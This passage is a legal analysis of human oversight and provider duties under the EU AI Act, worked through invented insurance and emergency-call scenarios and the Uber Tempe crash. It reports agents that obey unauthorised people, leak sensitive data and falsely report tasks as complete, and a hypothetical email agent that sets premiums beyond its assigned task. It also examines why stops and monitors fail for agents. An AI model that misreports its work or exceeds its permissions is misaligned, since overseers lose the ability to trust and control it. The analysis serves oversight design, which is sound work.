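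A good test result also becomes outdated. Langer and colleagues ask whether companies should repeat tests after every system update or change of personnel. The provider knows about the updates and the deployer knows about the personnel, so they would have to keep each other informed. No provision expressly requires the deployer to tell the provider when its reviewers change.

Harmonised standards could settle how much testing is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that these standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep their knowledge up to date. They suggest that empirically testing each oversight arrangement might be the best method, but expect little support for requiring something so expensive for all high-risk systems. A cheaper option would be a checklist verified by psychologists. Langer and colleagues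 warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible. Small companies without a compliance department may instead avoid using AI when they cannot tell what the law requires of them.

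## An insurer that turns a general-purpose agent into a high-risk system

In the hiring and stadium examples, the software company was the provider from the start. But a deployer can become the provider through what it does with another company's system. Suppose a software company markets and sells an AI agent for office administration that can read documents, send emails and operate other software by itself. In January 2028, a health insurer licenses the agent, connects it to applicants' medical questionnaires and the insurer's price tables, and instructs it to assess each applicant's risk and set the premium.

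The example is invented. No authority has applied these rules yet, so the analysis rests on the text of the Act, the Commission's draft guidelines and academic work.

The insurer's use is high-risk because point 5(c) of Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. PensionsEurope (2026), which represents pension funds, objects that the draft guidelines also mention personal pensions under this point, but that doesn't affect health insurance, which is in the Act itself. According to *High risk AI in financial services*, a note on the draft by the law firm William Fry, point 5(c) does not cover systems used only for claims management or product design. A pricing system is still covered if it also helps to detect fraud.

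The insurer also could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the work among several agents, with one handling the medical files, another the risk score and another the price. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system.

### Three ways to become the provider

Article 25(1) lists three ways a deployer, distributor, importer or other party becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page gives the amended text.

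One way the insurer could become a provider is by putting its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. Rebranding the office agent would not have this effect, because the agent was not high-risk when the insurer bought it. If the insurer had instead bought a finished premium-setting system and put its logo on it, it would have become the provider even without modifying the system. The insurer's contract with the software company could still allocate the obligations differently.

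Another is to make a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. Suppose the finished system recommends premiums to an underwriter, the employee who decides on what terms to insure someone. The insurer then adds data from fitness trackers and lets the system send binding offers by itself. If the system's provider did not plan for these changes in its conformity assessment, the insurer has most likely made a substantial modification, since removing the underwriter affects compliance with Article 14.

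Smaller changes are harder to judge. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a retailer that takes a tool for ranking job applicants, feeds it attendance data and uses it to evaluate staff for promotion. He thinks this is probably a substantial modification, but he is less sure about a retailer that only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's configuration menu. An insurer that raised the threshold for human approval in such a menu would be in a similar position. Whether the change counts as a substantial modification should depend on whether the provider assessed that setting beforehand, which is another reason for providers to state the range of values they consider safe.

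The insurer in this example falls under Article 25(1)(c), which applies to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. The software company sold an office assistant, and the insurer turned it into a pricing system. Schnurr analyses a similar case, in which a company uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and concludes that the legal trigger is the new purpose, not any technical change. The insurer therefore cannot avoid Article 25(1)(c) by arguing that it only wrote plain-language instructions and did not change the software.

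Whether Article 25(1)(c) applies also depends on the software company's sales material. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk from the outset if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. If the software company had sold the agent this way, it would already have been the provider of a high-risk system, and the insurer would remain a deployer. In this example, the company's materials consistently limit the agent to office administration, so the insurer makes it high-risk.

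### Changes of purpose that nobody announces

An insurer may also end up with a high-risk use without intending to. Schnurr discusses a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its staff, some of whom then use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. He finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider, and warns that a low threshold for provider status would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems.

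A sensible test would be whether the organisation chose the use. The insurer has changed the system's purpose if its head of underwriting gives everyone a template for requesting a risk grade from the assistant, but it has hardly done so if one underwriter pastes in a medical report and asks for a summary.

This test works less well when the agent takes on the task without being told to. Suppose the insurer set up the agent only to answer customers' emails, but gave it access to the quoting software. A customer mentions a recent diabetes diagnosis, and the agent calculates a new premium and offers it. Nobody at the insurer decided to use AI for pricing. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such cases and asks for further guidance. The phrase "modify the intended purpose" suggests a more deliberate act, though one could argue that an insurer that gives an agent the means to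 set prices has accepted that the agent may set them. The insurer can avoid the question by not giving an email agent access to the quoting software.

### One organisation with both jobs

Once the insurer becomes the provider, the software company is no longer the provider of that specific system, though it can still sell the agent to other customers. The insurer takes over the provider's duties in Article 16, which include meeting the human oversight requirements in Article 14. Before it uses the agent for pricing, it must identify the oversight measures built into the system and those the deployer implements, write the technical documentation and instructions for use, and carry out a conformity assessment. The insurer is also still the deployer, so it must assign oversight to competent people under Article 26.

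Unlike the retailer with its hiring tool, the insurer must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, which covers private companies that use AI for the insurance purposes in point 5(c). It must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment when circumstances change. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the assessment suits agents, because it is done once or periodically and an agent's behaviour may change much more often.

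Being both provider and deployer has some advantages for oversight. The insurer knows how many underwriters it has and what they can do in a day, which the provider of the hiring tool had to guess. It can test the oversight measures with the people who will later carry them out, and it cannot blame anyone else for poor instructions. The dispute over whether deployers must carry out the provider's measures also matters less, because the insurer, as provider, must ensure that people can oversee the system effectively anyway.

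However, the insurer writes its own instructions, so it has no separate deployer with a reason to complain if they are vague or unworkable, as an employer would have with its supplier. The managers who pay for the underwriters' time may also decide how much review the instructions require. For insurance pricing, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, so the first outsider to examine the oversight measures in detail could be an authority responding to a complaint. The insurer could reduce the conflict of interest by having its compliance department choose the measures and its underwriting department carry them out, but the Act does not require this.

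The insurer is also responsible for built-in measures in software that it did not write. It can place an approval step between the agent and the system that issues policies. But it may not be able to make the agent pause safely mid-task, or keep a usable record of the agent's steps, unless the software company supports this. If the insurer can't find another way to make oversight effective, Article 14(1) does not allow it to use the agent for pricing.

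### What the original provider owes

Article 25(2) requires the software company to cooperate closely with the insurer and to give it the necessary information, the technical access it can reasonably expect and other assistance. The Omnibus added three things that this must include where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets the provider's requirements;
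- the system's known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

All three can help the insurer design oversight, although the provision does not expressly mention oversight. The documentation should cover which of the agent's actions the software logs and what happens to a half-finished task when someone stops the agent. With technical access, the insurer could run the agent on invented applicants, plant errors in their medical records and see whether its underwriters catch them.

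Knowing the agent's failure modes may help the insurer most. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* cites a study in which researchers attacked live agents to find their weaknesses and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and reported tasks as complete when they were not. An insurer that knows about the false reports will not rely on the agent's statement that it has checked an applicant's medical history.

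The duty does not override trade secrets, and Article 25(2) sets no deadline and does not settle who pays. The software company may also lack full access to information about the underlying model if another firm built it. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT model. In such cases, the insurer would depend on agreements further up the supply chain.

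### When the original provider opts out

The software company owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The drafting is awkward because this exception covers the whole paragraph of the Act, including the rule that releases the original provider. Read literally, a company that forbids high-risk uses would stay the provider of the insurer's pricing system, while a company that tolerates them would be released. This is unlikely to be the intention, since the rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documentation.

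Companies that sell general-purpose agents have a strong incentive to forbid high-risk uses in all their materials. Under the draft guidelines, they must consistently limit an agent's use or exclude high-risk uses to keep it out of the high-risk category, and forbidding those uses is the simplest way to do so. It would also normally end their duty to cooperate. The duty will probably help more often when a customer repurposes a narrow tool whose maker never thought to forbid the new use, or modifies or rebrands a system that was already high-risk.

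The opt-out does not reduce the insurer's own duties. It must still document the system and make it overseeable, with less information to do it. It has several options:

- It can buy a system that its provider sells for insurance pricing. The insurer would then be only the deployer, unless it rebranded or substantially modified the system.
- It can offer to pay the software company for help. The company may refuse, because the draft guidelines count contractual arrangements as evidence of the intended purpose, and a contract to support premium-setting could make the company the provider of a high-risk system.
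- It can test the agent from outside, for example by submitting pairs of invented applicants who differ only in their postcode, and build its own controls around it. This may reveal unfair prices, but it will not explain them.
- It can keep the agent out of pricing and use it for claims. Having the agent only prepare medical summaries for pricing is riskier, because the draft guidelines refuse the exemption for preparatory tasks if the output materially influences the decision.

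If the software company also develops the underlying model, the insurer may be able to rely on a separate duty in Article 53, which requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies further down the supply chain the information they need to comply with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues describe this duty but do not consider the disclosures detailed enough for hands-on oversight of agents.

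The insurer also takes a commercial risk by using the agent against the company's wishes. If the licence forbids high-risk uses, the company could cut off access, and the insurer would have to price its policies some other way at short notice.

### The case against Article 14(4) for agents

Even if the software company cooperates fully, the insurer still has to find oversight measures that work for an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) depends on a form of control that is hard to establish over agents, in which people can follow what the system is doing in real time and halt or reverse its actions. Agents can act too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and people have only a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions.

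They are also sceptical of two common safeguards. An emergency stop triggered by certain events works only if someone has specified those events in advance, which is difficult when the agent meets new situations. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions are irreversible. Even where effective oversight is possible, it may cost so much that it defeats the purpose of using an agent.

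The paper opens with a pricing failure. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked, and ended the month with a loss. A later version with better models and a second agent as its manager did much better at Anthropic, but lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*. Newer models may well avoid these mistakes. But one underpriced cube would hardly have alarmed a human overseer, and the problem became clear only over many sales.

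How far the objection applies to the insurer depends on what its underwriters check. Suppose, as a rough example, that it receives 1,000 applications a day and the agent takes 40 steps on each, such as opening a file, looking up a diagnosis or writing to a doctor. Checking all 40,000 steps at 30 seconds each would take about 333 hours a day. Checking only the 1,000 final premiums, at six minutes each, would take 100 hours. If underwriters check only refusals and surcharges above 20%, and these make up 80 applications, the work would take eight hours, which one person could almost do in a day.

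Insurance pricing is therefore easier to oversee than many other agent tasks, because the agent's steps lead to a single offer that a person can hold back. The objection is more convincing for steps that take effect before the offer, such as sending an applicant's medical details to the wrong doctor, and for patterns across thousands of offers.

### Which measures still work

The insurer can use four kinds of control without following every step the agent takes. Each has a part that the insurer builds into the system and a part that its staff carry out.

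| Measure | Built-in part | Staff's part | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent's accounts open only certain files and programs | Decide what the agent needs | Bad judgements based on files it may open |
| Approval threshold | Software holds back refusals and large surcharges | Decide those cases | Many small overcharges |
| Spending limit | The payment system caps what the agent can spend | Set the cap and investigate when the agent reaches it | Harm that costs the insurer nothing |
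| Halt | A control cuts off the agent's access and passes open cases to staff | Decide when to stop, and take over the work | Offers already sent |

Permissions are probably the most dependable, because they work however fast the agent acts and do not depend on the agent following instructions. An agent without access to the email system cannot send medical details by email. The insurer can also enforce permissions through its own IT systems, even if the software company refuses to help.

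An approval threshold works only if ordinary software outside the agent applies it. If the agent decides which surcharges are large enough to need approval, a mistake in its calculation can also hide the case from the underwriter. Underwriters also don't see surcharges below the threshold, so small errors can add up unnoticed. If the agent overcharges 10,000 people with mild asthma by €4 a month, they lose €480,000 a year in total. To find such errors, the insurer has to compare premiums across groups of customers and review a random sample of ordinary offers.

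Spending limits mainly protect the insurer, whereas human oversight under Article 14(2) is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The limits can stop an agent from ordering thousands of unnecessary medical reports, but they do not stop it from overcharging applicants, because that costs the insurer nothing. A cap on the surcharge the agent can impose without approval would do more for applicants.

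Stopping the agent would not be enough to bring it to the halt "in a safe state" that Article 14(4)(e) requires, because applicants may be waiting for cover they need next week. In a safe state, existing policies would continue and the insurer would have enough underwriters to take over the open applications. The insurer can correct a wrong premium later and refund the difference, but it can't undo the decision of someone who saw the wrong price and went without insurance.

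These controls change how Article 14(3) divides the work. The deployer's staff mostly review individual results when they oversee a hiring tool, but with an agent they spend more of their time setting limits beforehand and looking for patterns afterwards. Oversight of an agent also depends more on the provider's permission settings, logs and stop function. A software company that sold the agent for insurance pricing would have had to supply these functions with safe settings, but in this example the insurer has to do the provider's work as well as the deployer's.

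### Oversight before the agent acts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical paper of September 2026, offers a reply to the objection about control. It accepts that people cannot review an agent's steps one by one without losing the benefit of using an agent. It proposes that the person in charge should exercise much of the control before the agent starts, by writing down the conditions under which it may act. These conditions have four parts, which for the insurer might look like this:

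- **Purposes:** price each application accurately, and put accuracy before speed.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** use only the questionnaire and reports the applicant has agreed to share, and never contact an employer.
- **Considerations:** treat people with similar health risks alike, and keep medical information confidential.
- **Escalation triggers:** hand the case to an underwriter if the diagnosis is unfamiliar, the documents conflict or the surcharge exceeds 20%.

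Training can make the agent respond to these conditions, and technical barriers inside and outside it can enforce some of them. Afterwards, the person in charge inspects what the agent did, revises the conditions and starts the next round.

The inspection is meant to find patterns that single decisions do not reveal. In the paper's example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week most of the declined requests come from students who need supervision. The research leader would never have approved of this, but had not thought to write a rule against it. An insurer could similarly discover that most of the agent's small surcharges fall on people whose medical records come from abroad.

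This approach fits much of Article 14(4). The paper links readable records to the overseer's ability to monitor the system, and it links escalation triggers and technical barriers to the ability to override or stop the system. But limits set in advance cannot replace the overseer's power under Article 14(4)(d) to reject a particular premium, and the paper presents them as a complement to intervention.

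The proposal only partly answers Gardhouse and colleagues. It shows that people can control an agent without watching it in real time, but someone still has to choose the escalation triggers in advance. Gardhouse and colleagues see the same difficulty in emergency stops. A general trigger, such as "hand over any unfamiliar case", avoids listing every event, but it works only if the agent or a separate monitor detects unfamiliar cases. Inspection can correct what the triggers miss, but only after the first applicants have received a wrong premium.

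The paper warns that written conditions and inspection schedules can create an illusion of control. It concludes that current agents do not appear to meet its technical demands, and that organisations that cannot meet them should postpone high-risk uses. It leaves open whether going ahead would violate Article 14, because Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to the risks, autonomy and context of each system. An insurer whose underwriters approve every premium would have a much better defence than one whose agent sends binding offers by itself.

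When an agent causes harm, the paper assigns responsibility according to what failed. The person in charge answers for badly chosen conditions and careless inspection, and the provider answers if the software fails to apply reasonable conditions. Under the AI Act, the insurer is both provider and deployer, so it answers for both kinds of failure. If the agent ignores a clear instruction never to contact employers, the fault may lie in software that the insurer did not write, but the software company is no longer the provider of that system. The insurer would have to seek compensation from the company under their contract or other law.

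A company that only deploys a high-risk agent might also become a provider by writing such conditions, if doing so counts as a substantial modification. The paper treats this as unsettled. Tightening the agent's permissions within the range that the provider has assessed should not count, because counting it would penalise deployers for careful oversight. Giving the agent a new task or removing an approval step that the provider relied on is much more likely to count.

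The proposal also assumes that one person is in charge of the agent. The paper does not extend it to institutions, which would take further work. At an insurer, the sales department may want quick offers, the actuaries accurate prices and the compliance department more review. Someone has to decide which aim prevails when they conflict, and the underwriter who later oversees the agent may have had no say in that decision.

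## A system assembled from third-party parts

Unlike the insurer, which depended on one company's software, many providers build their high-risk systems from models, tools and data services bought from several companies. For example, a software company might sell ambulance services a system that grades emergency calls by urgency. One supplier's speech model transcribes the caller's words, a second supplier's general-purpose language model grades the call from the transcript, and a third supplier's online map service finds the address. The software company wrote only the call handler's screen and the code that connects the parts.

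The example is invented, but Annex III lists the classification of emergency calls, so the system would be high-risk. The software company is the provider, the ambulance service is the deployer and the call handler is the overseer. The other three companies are component suppliers, third parties that supply something used or integrated in a high-risk system.

Article 14 applies to the whole system, and the system's provider is responsible for meeting it. If call handlers cannot tell when the speech model has misheard a caller, the software company is in breach, even though it did not build the speech model and cannot look inside it. The suppliers have no duties under Article 14 for this system.

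This allocation makes sense because errors pass from one part to the next. Suppose the speech model transcribes "not breathing" as "now breathing". The language model receives only the text, so it grades the call as less urgent, and may do so with high confidence. Each supplier could test its own part thoroughly without discovering this. If each of the three parts is right in 95% of calls and their errors are independent, all three are right in only about 86%. Only the software company can test the parts together and decide what the call handler needs to see.

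### The agreement with each supplier

Article 25(4) is meant to give the provider the help it needs from its suppliers. In the amended text that the AI Act Service Desk publishes, the provider and each supplier must specify "by written agreement" the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance. The agreement must reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art and enable the provider to comply fully with the Act. Like the other high-risk rules, this duty applies from December 2027 at the earliest.

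The duty falls on both parties, so a large model company cannot refuse to negotiate with a small provider, though it can refuse particular requests. Schnurr argues in his paper on information sharing that a supplier has to meet only requests that are necessary for a specific obligation of the provider. He suggests that the provider may ask for more from a supplier whose part affects the system's risks more. For example, the language model's supplier would have to answer more questions than the supplier of the fonts on the call handler's screen.

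The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may recommend voluntary model terms for these contracts but does not have to. If it does, it must take into account the contractual needs of particular sectors and publish the terms free of charge. Small providers would benefit most from model terms on oversight, since they could point to an official text when a supplier offers only its standard contract.

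### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus added AI models to the list of things a component supplier may supply. The list already included "components", which Schnurr, writing before the amendment took effect, understood to include models. The change therefore mostly rules out an argument that model suppliers could have made, that the list did not cover them. During negotiations on the amendments, officials in the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*.

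The second change has more force. It adds point (da) to Article 99(4), which lists the breaches that can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The new point covers Article 25(4) and also Article 25(2), which requires the original provider to help a company that has turned its system into a high-risk one.

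However, point (da) refers to the obligations "of providers and operators", and the Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The company behind the general-purpose language model is a provider, because the Act defines providers to include developers of such models. The map company may not be an operator of any kind. It would owe the software company a written agreement as a "third party", but an authority might be unable to fine it for refusing one. Article 99(1), under which member states set penalties for other breaches, also refers only to operators.

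Article 25(4) also leaves unclear what counts as a breach. It requires the parties to "specify" the assistance. If the speech company signs a good agreement and then never sends the promised test results, the software company can sue for breach of contract. To fine the speech company as well, an authority would have to argue that the duty includes keeping the agreement. The aim of enabling the provider to comply supports this argument, but courts tend to read penalty rules narrowly.

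### Open-source parts

Article 25(4) does not apply to third parties that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. If the software company replaced its speech model with a free and open-source one, that model's developers would not have to make an agreement with the company.

This exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, so the developer of an open language model is still formally required to have a written agreement with the provider. But a provider can download such a model without ever contacting the developer. The two are then unlikely to have a written agreement unless the licence counts as one, and a standard open-source licence does not cover what a call handler needs to know.

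The provider may lose less for human oversight than it seems. If the software company runs a downloaded model on its own servers, it can read the model's confidence values, keep its own logs, stay on one version for as long as it likes and switch the model off. It lacks the developer's knowledge, for instance of errors found in testing. A provider that builds on a closed model might have to negotiate for all of these things. Article 14 has no exception for systems with open-source parts.

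### When the product manufacturer is the provider

For AI in physical products, the company that developed the AI may be only a component supplier. Article 25(3) covers high-risk AI systems that are safety components of products covered by Section A of Annex I. The product's manufacturer counts as the provider if the AI is placed on the market with the product under the manufacturer's name or trademark, or is put into service under that name or trademark after the product is on the market.

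A boiler maker that buys combustion software and sells it inside its own-brand boiler is therefore the provider of the AI system. It has to decide what the household or the heating engineer can see and switch off, and it needs an agreement with the software company to do so. It would also be the provider if it later added the software, under its own name, as an update to boilers already in people's homes.

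Makers of industrial machines would have been in the same position, but the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, where Article 25 does not apply. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and four other articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Article 25 is not among them. A manufacturer that builds a supplier's vision system into a packaging robot may therefore have to design the robot so that people can oversee it, but have no right under the AI Act to the supplier's help. It would have to secure that help in the purchase contract.

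### Suppliers the provider never deals with

Suppose the second supplier built its grading service on another company's language model. The software company has a contract with the grading service but not with the model's developer. Schnurr describes two ways for information to reach the provider in such cases. Every supplier can send it directly, or it can pass along the chain from the developer to the grading service and then to the provider.

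The wording of Article 25(4) favours direct agreements, since it mentions only the provider and the third party. Schnurr still recommends a chain of agreements, in which each company deals only with those it already has contracts with. A provider often cannot identify every company further up the supply chain, and those companies may not know that their product has ended up in a high-risk system.

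The recommendation is practical, but Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) does not clearly require the developer to tell the grading service anything, so the chain depends on what each company has negotiated with the next. The chain also delays warnings. If each company takes a week to pass one on, call handlers learn of a fault in the model two weeks late. For urgent warnings, the provider should at least ask its direct supplier for a contact at the developer.

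Some services become part of the system only while it is running. For example, the software company might let the language model search the web when a caller mentions an unfamiliar chemical. The search company does not know that its results affect an emergency call, and it has signed no agreement with the software company. Free search engines are usually not open-source, so the open-source exemption usually does not apply. Schnurr considers a written agreement infeasible for such services. He would limit Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system.

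This would be fair to the search company, which can't assist a provider it doesn't know about. But the software company would still be responsible under Article 14 for whatever the search returns. The software company would do better to let the model consult only a fixed database of hazardous substances whose owner has signed an agreement.

### Suppliers that rule out high-risk uses

Schnurr also proposes letting suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms of service or contracts. He would treat the exclusion as evidence that the supplier has no contract concerning a high-risk system. The exclusion would not protect a supplier that advertised its product for high-risk uses or knowingly accepted such a use.

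He argues mainly that duties meant for high-risk systems could otherwise spread to much of the digital economy. Suppliers that find the duties too uncertain might stop selling to high-risk providers, including those in medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

The Act's text gives the proposal little support. Article 25(4) lacks the opt-out that Article 25(2) gives original providers. Legislators did not add one when they amended both paragraphs in July 2026, although Schnurr had pointed out the difference a month earlier. His proposal avoids directly contradicting the text by making the exclusion a matter of evidence, but a supplier could often get much the same result as an opt-out by adding a sentence to its terms of service.

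Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, as part of a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. According to the paper, these companies bear no responsibility for its contents, but a broad right to exclude high-risk uses would benefit Microsoft, which sells AI models and services to other businesses.

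For the software company, a clear exclusion is at least better than a supplier that takes its money and then ignores its questions, because the company knows before it builds anything that it needs another language model. But most of the good models could come with the same exclusion. Providers would then have to choose between using a weaker model and using a better one in breach of its terms, without any help in making human oversight possible.

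### What the suppliers should provide for oversight

Schnurr lists the information that suppliers may need to share for six of the Act's articles, on subjects such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and logs. He says Article 14 needs a similar list but does not draft one. The table is an attempt at such a list for the emergency-call system.

| Item | Speech model | Language model | Map service |
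|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence values | One for each word | One for each urgency grade, with tests of its reliability | Whether the address is an exact match or a guess |
| Known failure modes | Strong accents, children's voices, background noise | Adding details the caller never mentioned | New roads, streets with the same name |
| Logs | Transcript and confidence values | Text received, grade and model version | Search, result and time |
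| Notice of version changes | Before every new version | Before every new version | Before changes to the search method, but not routine map updates |
| Way to halt the part | Call continues with sound only | Call handler grades the call from a list of questions | Call handler asks for the address |

The items correspond to what Article 14(4) requires overseers to be able to do. Call handlers need the confidence values to interpret an urgency grade, and the failure modes to understand when the system is likely to be wrong. Logs help the ambulance service notice changes, such as the system grading far fewer calls as urgent since Tuesday. People need the way to halt each part so that they can stop the system in a safe state, which for an emergency-call system means that callers still get through.

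Confidence values need the most care, because a language model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The supplier should say how it tested the values, and the software company can check them against past calls. If the model gave 200 grades with 90% confidence, about 180 should be right. If only 140 are, the values would mislead call handlers, and the software company should correct them or leave them off the screen.

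The need for notice of version changes is easy to overlook. Suppose the software company found that the speech model usually gives misheard words a confidence below 0.8, and set the screen to highlight words below that value. The supplier then releases a new version that gives the same mistakes a confidence of 0.85. The screen no longer highlights them, and call handlers may conclude that the transcripts have improved. With a few weeks' notice and access to both versions, the software company could test the new one and adjust the threshold.

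A supplier's part can also stop working without anyone requesting it, because the supplier withdraws a model or has an outage. The agreement should require the supplier to give as much warning as possible, and the software must alert the call handler at once that a part is missing. Otherwise, the call handler could take a blank urgency grade to mean that the call is not particularly urgent.

The supplier need not share all the items in the same way. Schnurr distinguishes information that a supplier sends unasked from information that the provider has to request. Version notices should be sent unasked, because the software company cannot ask about a change it has not heard of. Detailed logs can be provided on request, since the company needs them mainly when something has gone wrong. Schnurr also suggests publishing general information, sharing sensitive information under a confidentiality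 agreement, and giving the most sensitive information only to an authority or a trusted third party. The last option is poorly suited to human oversight, because a call handler cannot watch for a failure that the software company does not know about, even though an authority may be satisfied that the supplier has dealt with the weakness.

Information should also flow back to the suppliers. If call handlers keep correcting the transcripts of callers from one region, the speech company should hear about it, because its model probably makes the same mistakes in other customers' systems.

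### When a supplier withholds the confidence values

The software company has designed a built-in measure that uses the speech model's confidence values. The screen highlights words with low confidence values, and a "not urgent" grade does not take effect until the call handler has replayed them. An ambulance service receives 1,000 calls a day, and the system grades 500 of them as not urgent. Sixty of those 500 calls contain highlighted words. Replaying the words takes 30 seconds per call, or half an hour a day.

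The speech company then refuses to supply the confidence values, on the ground that competitors could use them to copy its model. The software can no longer pick out the 60 doubtful calls. The software company has several ways to respond:

- It can have the call handlers replay all 500 calls in full. At two minutes each, this would take nearly 17 hours a day.
- It can run a second speech model and highlight the words on which the two disagree. This costs more and misses any word that both models mishear in the same way.
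- It can tell the ambulance service in the instructions to "check transcripts carefully". This would turn a built-in measure into a deployer-implemented one without giving the call handlers any way to know which words to check.
- It can buy a speech model from a company that does supply the values.

Article 14(3)(a) requires built-in measures only "when technically feasible", so the software company might argue that the refusal made its measure infeasible. This argument is weak if other speech models supply confidence values, as many do, because the company could then have built the measure by choosing a different supplier. The argument would be stronger if no suitable model supplied them, but the company would still have to make oversight effective in some other way. The second speech model might be enough for that, but an instruction to check carefully would not be.

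The speech company may have breached Article 25(4). Schnurr argues that a supplier must provide at least the relevant information that the provider cannot reasonably obtain on its own. The speech company could reply that the software company can reasonably run a second model, but that gives only a rough substitute for confidence values, at extra cost. Competitors supply these values, which suggests that they are part of the state of the art.

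The speech company could also rely on trade secrets. Article 25(5) protects them only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3, which looks like a numbering mistake because paragraph 4 requires information sharing and paragraph 3 does not. Recital 88 supplies the missing protection by stating that suppliers should not have to compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. Even so, a confidentiality agreement and a limit on how many values the software company may store would probably protect the speech company well enough.

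Even if the software company is right, fining the supplier would not produce the missing values. The company should therefore ask for them before choosing a speech model and make them a condition of the contract. If it sells the system without an adequate replacement for them and a call handler misses a cardiac arrest, the market surveillance authority will turn to the software company first. The company may have a contractual claim against its supplier, and injured people may separately claim damages from component makers.

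### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built its own automated driving system into a Volvo XC90 and disabled a safety function that came with the car. It relied instead on a safety driver behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, to take over in an emergency.

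The AI Act did not apply to the crash, which happened in the United States six years before the Act entered into force. Even in the EU today, hardly any of the Act applies to cars. But Uber's role resembled that of both provider and deployer, with Volvo as a supplier and Vasquez as the overseer.

The main source on the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. They worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's system took control. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's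 commands if both sent them.

Uber's own system did not fully replace what Uber had switched off. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its classification of her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change it discarded the record of her previous movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

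The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such situations while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver during that second. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce its severity. Vasquez heard an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to do anything useful. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

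Volvo later simulated how its own braking system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British research centre also recreated the crash on a test track with the same model of car, which either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

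Uber's remaining safeguard was Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the half hour or so that the car was moving on public roads looking down. An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB describes long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. This is the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works, and it is closely related to automation bias.

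Uber had made this more likely. Until autumn 2017, two employees rode in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. It had a camera pointed at the driver but rarely checked the recordings. The checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers using their phones. Uber dismissed half of them and retrained the rest.

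The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

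In the terms of Article 14(3), Uber replaced a built-in measure with one that depended on a person, and then reduced the support for that person. The technical problems that had led Uber to switch off Volvo's braking turned out to be solvable. Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command would take priority. Volvo's safety functions now stayed on during automated driving. Uber also brought back the second employee and began to monitor drivers' attention in real time.

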